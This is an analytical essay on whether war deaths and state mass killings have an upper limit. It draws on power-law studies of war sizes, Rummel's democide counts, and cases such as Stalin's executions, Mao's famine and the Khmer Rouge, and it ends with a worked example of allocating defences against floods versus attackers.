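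The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) collected figures on what he called "deadly quarrels", from murders to world wars. He claimed that wars between states from 1820 to 1945 began at random and at a constant average rate, a pattern called a *Poisson process*. Under this model, a long peace makes the next war neither more nor less likely. He also claimed that the sizes of these wars followed a power law, the heavy-tailed pattern described earlier. The model is *stationary*, meaning that neither the rate nor the power law changes over time.

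Fagan, Knight and colleagues report in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) that Richardson found two density exponents, about 2.4 for quarrels with up to about 1,000 dead and about 1.5 for larger ones. The corresponding tail exponents are 1.4 and 0.5, so the ceiling matters much more for wars than for murders and riots. Richardson thought the variation in deaths over time could be random, with no trend towards more or less violence.

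### Testing Richardson's claims

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims with the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The list includes 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, one every 1.91 years on average. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths.

For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the best-fitting density exponent was 1.53. This gives a tail exponent of 0.53, so wars of at least a given size become only about 1.4 times rarer each time that size doubles. To check the fit, Clauset generated artificial sets of wars from the formula and measured how far each set deviated from it. About 78% deviated at least as much as the real wars did, so a power law is a plausible description. A similar test of the gaps between wars gave 13%, a weaker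 result but still a pass. The sizes show no sign of bunching below a limit, but with so few very large wars, a limit would be hard to see.

Clauset puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. One of the 95 wars in the data was that deadly, and about 52 wars begin in a century, so the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − (94/95)^52, or about 42%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a single war. It also cannot show whether there is a limit to how deadly a war can be, because Clauset's main model draws the size of each simulated war from those 95, and none was larger than the Second World War.

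He used the same simulations to examine the *long peace*, the relative lack of large wars since 1945. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. One such war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Yet 62% of the simulated histories, in which the risk never changed, contained a period at least as long with as few large wars.

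That test gives the chance of such a peace anywhere in the record. Someone with a reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, would test those 64 years alone. At the average rate for the whole record, about 8.5 large wars should have begun in them, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. That is stronger evidence of a change than 62%, but still weak.

Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before it became statistically significant. Having no large wars at all would shorten the wait by only a few decades, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has already ruled out that scenario. But a test that needs another century to detect a halving in the rate of large wars can easily miss a real change, so Clauset's result leaves the long peace unproven without showing that the risk has stayed the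 same.

### Cirillo and Taleb's corrected average

With a tail exponent of 0.53, the average death toll of a war is infinite unless there is a limit on how many people a war can kill. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses the world's population as that limit. Its data cover 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. The data also include some mass killings by governments. For its main estimates, the paper scales each toll to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths, whenever it happened.

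The standard formulas for heavy tails assume that there is no maximum, so Cirillo and Taleb first remove it. If L is the smallest toll counted, H is the population and Y is a conflict's toll, they replace Y with

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where log is the natural logarithm. This hardly changes the tolls of most wars. The Second World War goes from about 228 million deaths, on the 2015 scale, to about 232 million. But a war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and one that killed 99% would go from 7.1 billion to about 33 billion. As Y approaches the whole population, Z grows without limit.

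They then fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed tolls above 145,000. Its tail exponent is about 0.63, so its mean is infinite. They convert the fitted distribution back into real tolls, none of which can exceed 7.2 billion, and this makes the mean finite. It is about 37 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, compared with about 18 million for the simple average of the recorded tolls. With other thresholds, the corrected mean is 1.85 to 2.9 times the recorded average, and Cirillo and Taleb summarize the difference as at least 1.5 times. As with other heavy tails, the recorded average is too low because the record contains too few of the largest events.

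This method assumes a ceiling rather than finding one in the data. Cirillo and Taleb show that raising H to 9 billion increases the corrected mean only to about 40 million, so the exact population hardly matters. But if no war could kill more than a fifth of humanity, the same fitted tail would give a mean a little over half as large, which is close to the recorded average. Their correction therefore depends on assuming that wars far worse than any in their data are possible.

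### The largest wars as a share of humanity

No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the people alive. They give that figure for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period. The table compares it with three other conflicts:

| Conflict | Range of estimates | Central estimate | Share of humanity | Same share of 7.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 36–40 million | 38 million | 19% | 1.35 billion |
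| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 8–36 million | 13 million | 5% | 390 million |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–18 million | 15 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 48–85 million | 73 million | 3% | 228 million |

The comparison depends on what counts as one war. The Three Kingdoms deaths were spread over sixty years, at about 0.3% of humanity a year, whereas the Second World War killed about 0.5% a year. Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians often group many separate campaigns, especially ancient and medieval ones, under one name, which can make early wars look larger than they were.

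The ancient tolls are also doubtful. Scholars long estimated the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion from a fall in the population recorded by tax censuses, but some of that fall may be due to there being fewer tax collectors to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be ten times smaller. More recent tolls can be just as uncertain. For the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, Fagan and colleagues found totals from 10 million to 70 million, while the Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths and cover only the second phase of the war.

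To see how much such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb chose tolls at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and created 100,000 samples by removing up to 10% of the larger conflicts. The tail was still heavy enough for an infinite mean in more than 99% of those samples. The random tolls don't cover the full uncertainty, because the lowest estimate they used for the An Lushan rebellion is 8 million, far above the 1.3 million they consider conceivable. But the years since 1500 alone give similar results, with a tail exponent of about 0.7. Doubts about ancient China therefore affect the 19% record much more than the conclusion that wars have a heavy tail.

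### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. Others credit the United Nations, trade or the spread of democracy with making war less likely since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb reply that we cannot yet confirm any such change statistically. In their data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths are 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, any given sixty years has a 52% chance of passing without one.

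Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that concluding nothing changed after 1945 requires directly comparing the periods before and after. Fagan and colleagues looked for changes without choosing a date in advance. They used an algorithm that divides the list of wars into periods with different distributions of sizes, with a penalty for each extra division. Because many standard methods find false changes in heavy-tailed data, the researchers first tested methods on simulated data and kept the two that worked best. In the Correlates of War data, both found a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Several versions of the data also showed signs of changes around the 1830s and in 1994. This is better evidence for the long peace than Clauset's test could provide, although it also fits the view that 1910 to 1950 was unusually violent and the world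 then returned to normal.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. With the original death tolls, the estimated probability of a decline, averaged over wars of different sizes, was at most 37% for any turning point. When he divided the tolls by world population, the probability rose above 66% for turning points from 1940 onwards and was highest for 1947. He treats 66% as the threshold for calling a decline "likely", which still leaves a considerable chance of being wrong.

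Pinker divides war deaths by world population because the share of people killed approximates an individual's risk of being among the dead. Clauset objects that this scaling assumes deaths rise in proportion to population, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The world had about six times as many people in 2003 as in 1823, so if wars had stayed the same size, scaling would make the later ones look about one-sixth as large. Scaled figures are suited to estimating a person's own risk of dying in a war, but unscaled figures are more relevant to the largest number of people a war could kill, because population growth increases the number of possible victims.

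Even a real decline in war would not show that the worst possible war had become less deadly. Suppose wars of every size became half as common after 1950. The average number of deaths per year would fall by half, but the worst possible war would be as bad as before.

### How wars become large

A mechanism that stopped wars from growing would be better evidence of a limit than a gap in the record. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* by tracking yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars usually become large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. With each further year of war, there is about a 10% risk that the yearly toll will double and a 1% risk that it will grow at least tenfold.

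When a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year in battle, the fighting tends to become less intense the following year. Clauset and colleagues suggest this is because a single country may run short of people to fight, and because rebels have less capacity to escalate than governments. Wars between states, which can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies, were as likely to escalate as to calm down, however large they had become.

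The evidence about wars between states is thin because it comes from only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts. Clauset and colleagues simulated such wars by adapting their model of civil wars. They removed the brake, made the first year 20 times as deadly and let the intensity change twice as often. The simulated wars closely matched the sizes of real wars since 1823, but the researchers had chosen these adjustments to reproduce large wars, so the match only moderately supports the idea that no brake exists. Even without a brake, the size of the population limits how many people a war can kill.

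Their records of war sizes end in 2003 for wars between states and in 2008 for civil wars. They mention the war in Ukraine only to suggest that the West may have avoided a dramatic Russian escalation by increasing its aid slowly. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) covers more recent fighting, but it fits a power law to the deaths in individual events within those two wars, not to the sizes of whole wars. It also does not test whether another distribution would fit better. So neither study can show whether the wars of the 2020s follow the same pattern as earlier ones.

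### Did nuclear weapons raise the ceiling?

For most of history, no war could have killed nearly everyone. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy might spread to Gaul but could not affect Australia. They think modern weapons and global connections have made it possible to kill the whole population for the first time. If so, most of their 565 conflicts took place under a lower limit on deaths than the one they use.

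Nuclear weapons may also have made large wars less frequent, since a government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. But a drop in the number of wars can hide a rise in expected deaths. Suppose deterrence halved the number of wars of every size, but nuclear weapons raised the ceiling on a war's death toll tenfold. With a tail exponent of 0.53, the average toll of a war would roughly triple, so expected deaths per year would rise by almost half. Historians would still see several quiet decades, because the huge wars behind the increase would be too rare to appear in them.

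Deterrence has also come close to failing. 80,000 Hours' *Great power war* describes how an American U-2 spy plane went off course near the North Pole on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It strayed into Soviet airspace while both sides were preparing for a possible nuclear war. Counts of battle deaths leave out near misses like this one.

Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, consider whether the difficulty of supplying and directing ever larger armies might limit the size of wars. They accept that humans probably could not have driven themselves extinct through war in the past, but think this is no longer true. They also describe a rough estimate of the chance of a war that would kill everyone, which assumes that a new war begins about every two years and that war deaths follow a power law all the way up to 8 billion.

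Clauset's exponent gives a similar estimate of about 1.7% per century. But an exponent one standard error higher or lower would give about 0.7% or 4.5%, and both figures require extrapolating the formula to a war about 480 times as deadly as the largest in the data. The calculation also counts all 8 billion victims as battle deaths, although a nuclear war would mostly kill civilians.

Clare separately put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an online essay, disputes that figure. In a reply to the essay, Clare agreed that 1% was very likely too high, because other models that fit past wars imply much lower chances, but called the essay's own figure implausibly small. Past wars can't show which model is right, because the models' predictions differ mainly for kinds of war that have never happened.

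### What the record can rule out

The largest past war shows that any limit on the share of humanity a war can kill must be at least 3%, and perhaps 19%. If Clauset's heavy-tailed power law continues beyond the Second World War, any war deadlier than that one has a 69% chance of being more than twice as deadly and a 30% chance of being more than ten times as deadly.

The exponent does not help locate the upper limit, because two kinds of harm can become rarer with size in the same way and still stop at very different points. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports density exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three data sets on conflicts, and 1.51 for both earthquakes and wildfires. Yet from 1900 to 2013, the earthquakes in its data killed about 2.6 million people, while the wildfires killed 3,665.

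The absence of a near-total catastrophe does limit how probable such a war could have been. If each century had carried a 14% chance of a war that killed more than a fifth of humanity, the chance of twenty centuries without one would be about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore evidence against any constant risk higher than 14% per century. It is compatible with a risk of 10% per century, or with no risk at all.

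If nuclear weapons raised the limit on how much harm a war can do, only the years since 1945 are directly relevant. By the same standard, eighty-one years without a nuclear war rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.6%. Even a much longer record would be misleading about the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to study it would find that extinction had not yet occurred, however likely it had been. To estimate the upper limit, people need other evidence, such as how many warheads countries could launch and how far smoke from burning cities would reduce the world's harvests.

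## What has limited the harm done by rulers, states and other powerful actors?

Unlike an army at war, a government that attacks unarmed people under its control may meet almost no resistance. If the number of people it could kill were the only limit on the harm, we would expect the most capable states to do the most killing, and to stop only when somebody overpowered them or no victims remained.

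### Rummel's count of government killing

In *20th Century Democide*, the first chapter of *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel defines *democide* as the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments. The term covers genocide, executions without trial, deaths from overwork in labour camps and famines that governments cause on purpose, but not deaths in battle. Rummel collected about 8,200 estimates from more than a thousand sources. For each of 219 regimes and other groups, he worked out the lowest and highest believable tolls and chose a figure in between. These figures add up to about 169 million deaths from 1900 to 1987, more than four times the number he gives for deaths in battle. He thought the true total could be as high as 360 million.

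Most deaths from government killings, like most deaths from wars, come from a few cases. Fifteen of the 219 regimes and groups killed at least a million people each, and together they killed 151 million, about 89% of the total. The Soviet Union killed nearly 62 million, more than a third of the total.

Rummel concluded that unchecked power is the best predictor of this killing. In *Statistics of Democide* (1997), he scored 214 regimes by how completely their rulers controlled politics, the economy and private life. Democracies scored lowest and totalitarian states highest. This score had a correlation of 0.50 with the killing of a regime's own people, higher than any of his other political measures. Differences in power therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in killing, which he measured on a logarithmic scale. Killing also rose more steeply towards the top of the power scale.

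Rummel's explanation is that in a democracy, churches, unions, companies, parties and newspapers pull officials in different directions. Few officials can agree on a plan to murder their fellow citizens, and those who try risk exposure. Rummel attributes only about 1% of the deaths to democracies. Nearly all of their victims were foreigners, such as the civilians killed when Britain and the United States bombed German and Japanese cities. He argues that officials hid such killing from their own public. These restraints did much less to protect people who had no vote and no way to complain.

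### Are Rummel's figures too high?

The political scientist Barbara Harff (2017), in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, repeats her 1996 criticism that Rummel's figures are almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". His total also depends on which deaths count as intentional. He later raised it to 262 million, partly because he had increased his figure for killings in colonies and decided that China's government intended the deaths in the 1959–61 famine. Harff also defends him, pointing out that killers rarely count their victims accurately and that he published the full range of estimates for each case.

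Her criticism weakens Rummel's total more than his ranking of regimes. He attributes 128 million of the 151 million deaths under the fifteen worst regimes to communist governments and Nazi Germany. If the Soviet toll were 10 million instead of nearly 62 million, those governments would still account for about three quarters of the reduced total.

### Powerful states that did not commit mass murder

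A list of the worst killers can't show how dangerous power is, because it leaves out powerful states that killed few or no people. *Statistics of Democide* only partly addresses this problem. Rummel identified 432 state regimes, of which 141 had committed democide. His sample included all 141 but only 73 of the other 291, which he chose to represent a variety of cultures and types of government. As a result, about two thirds of the regimes in the sample had committed democide, compared with one third of all regimes.

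This can make power look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the sample included 50 very powerful regimes and 40 of them had killed, a rate of 80%. If each of the other ten represented four powerful regimes that had not killed, the true rate would be 50%. The actual error could be larger or smaller, because Rummel did not choose the 73 regimes at random.

Harff cites Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as highly authoritarian states that have not committed murder on a vast scale. Saudi Arabia is a weaker counterexample to Rummel's argument than it seems, because Rummel measured control over the whole of society. He noted that a Saudi king may face fewer political checks than a Soviet leader did while leaving more of society alone. Sri Lanka is a stronger counterexample. In 1989–90 its democratic government sent military squads to hunt members and suspected supporters of a rebel movement, and between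 13,000 and 30,000 people died.

Harff concludes that power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. In her statistical work, when other risk factors were present, state collapse was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder in autocracies as in democracies. Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) argues that political upheaval predicts the start and severity of such killing better than concentrated power does, and finds civil war the most consistent predictor of its start. Chesler and Verdeja (2025), in *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, add that a country's type of government usually changes too slowly to explain why killing begins in a particular year.

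Weak states can also be dangerous. In *The Role of State Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, Ahram (2014) observes that massacres and ethnic cleansing now seem to come mainly from states that cannot keep order, where militias often do the killing with or without official permission. But a militia would struggle to kill tens of millions of people. Harff notes that the greatest tolls came from governments trying to remake a whole society to fit an ideology, which requires extensive control over that society.

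### Stalin's Soviet Union

Rummel's figure for the Soviet Union covers about seventy years and includes almost 40 million deaths in labour camps. Historians who have used the Soviet archives since they opened give much lower figures. Many now think 1.5 to 1.7 million people died because of the camps between 1930 and 1953, although some argue that the records leave out prisoners released when close to death. Timothy Snyder, in *Hitler vs. Stalin: Who Killed More?* (2011), estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million people, or about 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

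The secret police kept their own count of executions, which J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and Viktor Zemskov published in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (1993):

| Year | Recorded executions |
|---|---|
| 1936 | 1,118 |
| 1937 | 353,074 |
| 1938 | 328,618 |
| 1939 | 2,552 |

A forecaster who expected as many Soviet executions in 1937 as in 1936 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 300. The number rose because the police had new orders, not because they had become 300 times more capable, as in the example of the garrison that executes twenty townspeople a year. In July 1937 Stalin and his colleagues approved regional quotas totalling about 76,000 executions. Regional officials asked for larger quotas, and the operation eventually killed about 387,000 people. The leadership stopped it in November 1938, and Stalin later had the head of the secret police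 shot. The police could have continued, and no foreign army or domestic rival had forced Stalin to stop.

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed more people than the executions. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft's *The Years of Hunger* (2004) puts the toll at 5.5 million to 6.5 million. The government made the famine worse by seizing grain and stopping hungry peasants from leaving the worst-hit regions. Its dependence on the peasants' labour did limit the harm, but only after millions had died. In 1933 it reduced its demands for grain and sent seed and food, giving priority to people who could work in the fields, because without them there would be no harvest.

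Stalin's death in March 1953 removed the main obstacle to change. Within a month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. They had selfish reasons to make the system less deadly, since Stalin had killed many of his closest colleagues and they could have been next. That August the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb. Its leaders could soon kill far more people than Stalin ever could, yet they killed far fewer, so capability alone does not determine how much harm a state does.

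### Mao's famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly. Officials merged farms into enormous communes and moved millions of peasants from the fields to building sites and makeshift steel furnaces. Local leaders competed to report record harvests, and the government based its share of the grain on these inflated reports. Between 1958 and 1960 the real grain harvest fell by more than a quarter. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. Frank Dikötter gives the higher figure in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010).

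Mao's power worsened the famine of the Great Leap Forward by suppressing information about it. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a purge of other doubters. Officials who knew that people were starving then had strong reason to keep quiet, and more people died in 1960 than in any other year of the famine.

Mao stayed in power through the famine, but from late 1960 the leadership let peasants farm private plots again, and in 1961 it began importing grain. It also sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. These changes suited Mao's aims, because he couldn't industrialize a starving country. But they also gave more influence to colleagues such as Liu Shaoqi, who blamed the famine mainly on human error. Their check on Mao lasted only until 1966, when he launched the Cultural Revolution,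 another violent campaign. Liu died in custody in 1969. Other leaders arrested the campaign's chief supporters within a month of Mao's death in 1976.

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because reporters expose hunger early and voters punish governments that ignore it. But elections and newspapers may do much less to reduce a steady, predictable loss of life, as happened in India. Jean Drèze and Sen, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), compared India's death rate in the mid-1980s, 12 per 1,000 people, with China's, which was 7. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. About every eight years, these extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's Great Leap Forward famine, which Drèze and Sen put at nearly 30 million. If the famine killed 45 million, it would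 take about twelve years.

### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. Rummel estimates that it killed over 31% of the population, a higher share than any other regime in his study. In *The boundaries of genocide*, Heuveline (2015) reconstructed the population many times from censuses and other data, varying the uncertain figures each time. He found a 95% range of 1.2 million to 2.8 million excess deaths (deaths beyond those that would have occurred anyway), with a median of 1.9 million, or 21% of the people at risk. Demographers at the tribunal that tried the surviving leaders reached a similar range of 1.7 million to 2.2 million, according to *Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* (2015).

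Even the lower percentage is exceptionally high. Heuveline compares the toll with an estimate that all the world's wars between 1985 and 1994 killed an average of 378,000 people a year, or about 1.4 million over a period as long as Pol Pot's rule. Cambodia probably lost more people than that, although it had only about 0.15% of the world's population.

The Khmer Rouge caused mass deaths with little advanced technology. Its leaders had almost complete control over where people lived, what they ate and whether they could leave. They emptied the cities, forced people to work in the countryside and destroyed much of the country's food production and medical care. Heuveline thinks hunger and disease may have killed more people than any of the campaigns against particular groups. Estimates of violent deaths range from about 100,000 to 1.1 million.

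The Khmer Rouge needed workers to grow rice, but this hardly restrained them, because they treated each worker as replaceable. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Cambodia 1975–1979* quotes one of their warnings: "To keep you is no gain; to lose you is no loss." Rivalry within the elite made the violence worse. According to an account on the French history website PHDN, it peaked in 1977 and 1978, when the revolutionaries purged one another, and continued until Vietnam invaded.

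The Khmer Rouge regime helped bring about its own defeat. In 1978 Pol Pot, fearing a Vietnamese attack, ordered an attack on Vietnam first, according to an online history course by Lumen Learning. Vietnam's army then invaded with a Cambodian force that included many former Khmer Rouge members, and took Phnom Penh in January 1979. The purges had helped create that force by giving survivors a reason to change sides. Surviving rivals in China could push for a change of policy from inside the government, but many in Cambodia could save themselves only by fleeing and returning with a foreign army.

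### Slavery and animal farming

Actors can cause great harm without wanting anyone to suffer. Atlantic slave traders wanted money, and they couldn't sell captives who died. The SlaveVoyages database, which historians compiled from shipping records, estimates that traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries and that about 10.7 million reached land. The other 1.8 million or so died at sea, and more people died before boarding or soon after landing.

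Rummel claimed that Soviet labour camps killed more than twice as many people as the whole African slave trade. If the lower estimates for the camps are right, more people died on Atlantic slave ships alone than in the camps under Stalin.

Enslaved people got little protection from their owners' financial interest in keeping them alive. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives overboard, and the ship's owners claimed the insurance money. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births for generations because planters found it cheaper to buy new captives than to let enslaved families raise children. New technology then made slavery more profitable elsewhere. The cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibres from seeds, appeared in the United States in 1793 and allowed planters to grow cotton across much of the South. The country's enslaved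 population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, although Congress had banned the import of captives from 1808.

Someone who kills to eliminate a group may stop when the group is gone, but a business that profits from a harm has no similar reason to stop. Slaveholders mostly gave up slavery because other people made them. Enslaved people overthrew it in Haiti. The British Parliament abolished it in most of the empire and compensated the owners, and the United States ended it only through a civil war.

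Competition can also put those who refuse to take part in harmful practices at a disadvantage. An online comment on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an essay on cruel leaders, gives the example of nineteenth-century child labour. Companies that refused on ethical grounds to employ children presumably went bankrupt more often, because their competitors had lower costs.

Industrial animal farming has grown in the same way. People slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and more than 80 billion a year by the early 2020s, most of them chickens, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The human population grew less than threefold in that time. Antibiotics and vitamin supplements made it easier to keep large flocks indoors, while breeders produced birds that grew much faster. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breeding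 line and a 2005 line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed about 4.2 kilograms, compared with about 0.9 for the 1957 birds. Such rapid growth can cause lameness and heart failure.

People disagree about how much animal suffering matters, so we can't just add these numbers to human deaths. But anyone who thinks it matters at all has to consider a harm that is easy to forecast from year to year, yet has grown tenfold in about sixty years. Consumer demand, production costs and welfare laws, such as the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, limit it. The animals can't vote, organize or appeal to a court, so any legal protection depends on people acting for them.

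### Do cruel leaders matter more than institutions?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the personalities of rulers deserve more attention. They use "malevolent" for people who score very highly on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao fit this description. Such people often strongly want power and may be unusually good at getting it. Once they have it, they can start wars, spread extreme ideologies and take reckless risks. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommend developing personality tests that candidates for powerful positions cannot cheat. They also fear that future technology could let a malevolent ruler live and govern indefinitely. The ruler's death would then no longer limit the harm, as it did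 in both the Soviet Union and China.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the historical evidence linking leaders' cruelty to atrocities is weak. Historians may notice signs of cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Lawless politics also favours people who are willing to murder their rivals, so the same conditions could produce both a cruel ruler and an atrocity. Althaus and Baumann think that ideologies have plausibly had a much greater effect on history than personalities. To support their view that personality still matters, they point out that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm.

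That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personality. Khrushchev had taken part in Stalin's purges, and after 1953 he governed with colleagues who were determined not to let another leader kill them. In 1964 they voted him out, and he retired on a pension.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, offers a better test of whether individual leaders matter because it studies leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with political conditions, so any change that follows is probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found that economic growth shifted after these deaths, mainly in autocracies. Their study concerns growth rather than killing, but it suggests that institutions determine how much a leader's personality can matter.

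A commenter who works on improving British government institutions objected that Althaus and Baumann had too quickly dismissed political reform because many people already work on it. The commenter suggested making it easier for parties to remove their leaders, limiting emergency powers and strengthening independent regulators. A later comment in the same discussion favours investigative journalism and help for whistleblowers over more technical solutions.

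Suppose that 2% of people would commit mass murder if they had absolute power, and that the world has 50 absolute rulers who are no better or worse than average. The chance that at least one of them would commit mass murder is about 64%. Screening that halved the proportion of dangerous people among rulers would reduce the chance to about 40%, and so would halving the number of absolute rulers. But having fewer absolute rulers would also help against those who kill out of ideology or indifference, whom a personality test might not detect. That is a good reason to put institutions that prevent absolute rule ahead of screening, although screening could still be useful.

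### Which limits came from outside?

If capability were the only limit, mass killings would end only when the killers lost the power to continue or ran out of victims. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* summarizes a study by Bridget Conley and Chad Hazlett of how 43 mass atrocities since 1945 ended, each with at least 50,000 civilian deaths:

| How the killing ended | Cases | Share |
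|---|---|---|
| The killers achieved their aims | 16 | 37% |
| They kept their power but turned to other methods | 16 | 37% |
| Somebody defeated them | 11 | 26% |

In about three quarters of the cases, then, the killers stopped without being defeated. Guatemala's army, for example, massacred Maya people between 1981 and 1983. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* describes a chapter in which Roddy Brett argues that the army stopped because it had achieved its goal, which was to secure control of a modern state, not to exterminate the Maya. *When states go bad* (Bellamy, 2015) likewise finds that about half of mass killings by states since 1945 ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had got what they wanted. Foreign armies very rarely intervened.

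The 43 cases may understate the importance of outside pressure, because the list omits any campaign stopped before it had killed 50,000 people. According to the World Peace Foundation, the researchers also tried to exclude deaths from the general conditions that a campaign creates, so their results are little help in understanding how famines end. Killers sometimes changed their methods for external reasons, such as rising military or economic costs, and sometimes because leaders or preferences changed on their own side.

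Outside force clearly ended the killing in Cambodia, while Stalin stopped the mass executions in 1938 to serve his own aims. Rivals within the elite restrained Mao for a few years, but he later destroyed them. The deaths of Stalin and Mao reduced the killing only because their successors wanted something different.

Dependence on labour is harder to classify. Famine would have reduced the food supply whatever Stalin and Mao wanted, but it restrained them only because they needed the peasants to produce food. A ruler who could get food and goods without those people would lose that reason to keep them alive. Dependence on labour also did not prevent suffering that left people able to work, as slavery shows.

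Most powerful actors have therefore done much less harm than they could have, so a state's capability alone is a poor guide to how many people it will kill next year.

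## Is a harm caused by an agent different from a harm caused by chance?

Unlike chance events, agents can look for weak points, change their plans when somebody strengthens a defence, and keep trying until they succeed. An enemy fleet may choose to attack a town because its sea wall is weak, but a weak wall doesn't make a storm more likely to hit. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes and turned to kidnapping. People therefore need to defend themselves differently against agents, though that doesn't yet show that harms from agents belong in a separate category.

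### Protecting two sites

Suppose that 1,000 people live at one site and 400 at another. A government has 600 units of protection, and each unit will save one person if disaster strikes the site where it is placed. A flood will hit one of the sites, with equal probability. If x units go to the larger site and the rest to the smaller one, the expected loss is

½ × (1,000 − x) + ½ × (400 − (600 − x)) = 400.

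Since x cancels out, every split is equally good, provided that neither site gets more units than it has people. An attacker who can see the defences, however, will strike wherever more people are unprotected:

| Units at larger site | Units at smaller site | Expected deaths from flood | Deaths from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 429 | 171 | 400 | 571 |
| 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
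| 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The second row shows the units divided in proportion to population, which seems fair but allows 171 more deaths than the best defence against the attacker.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved a general version of this problem in *Nature plays with dice*. They found that a defender facing chance should concentrate resources on the sites where they prevent the most expected damage, while a defender facing an adversary should spread resources to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither rule divides resources proportionally.

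In the table, the best defence against the attacker gives everything to one site, but only because the smaller site can lose at most 400 people. With 800 units of protection, the government should place 700 at the larger site and 100 at the smaller one, leaving 300 people unprotected at each. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012) give the formula in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*. If an attack on an undefended site would do damage b, and each unit of protection there prevents damage a, the site should get (b − θ)/a units, or none if b is less than θ. θ (theta) is the most damage the attacker can still do at any site, and it falls as the budget grows.

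The two rules conflict when the flood is more likely at one site. If it has a 60% chance of hitting the smaller site, the government should protect all 400 people there and send the other 200 units to the larger site, for an expected loss of 320 people. But an attacker could then kill 800, more than under any other split in the table. A government that doesn't know which threat it faces can place all 600 units at the larger site and lose 400 people on average in either case. Placing them all there is the better choice if the chance of facing an attacker is above 1 in 6.

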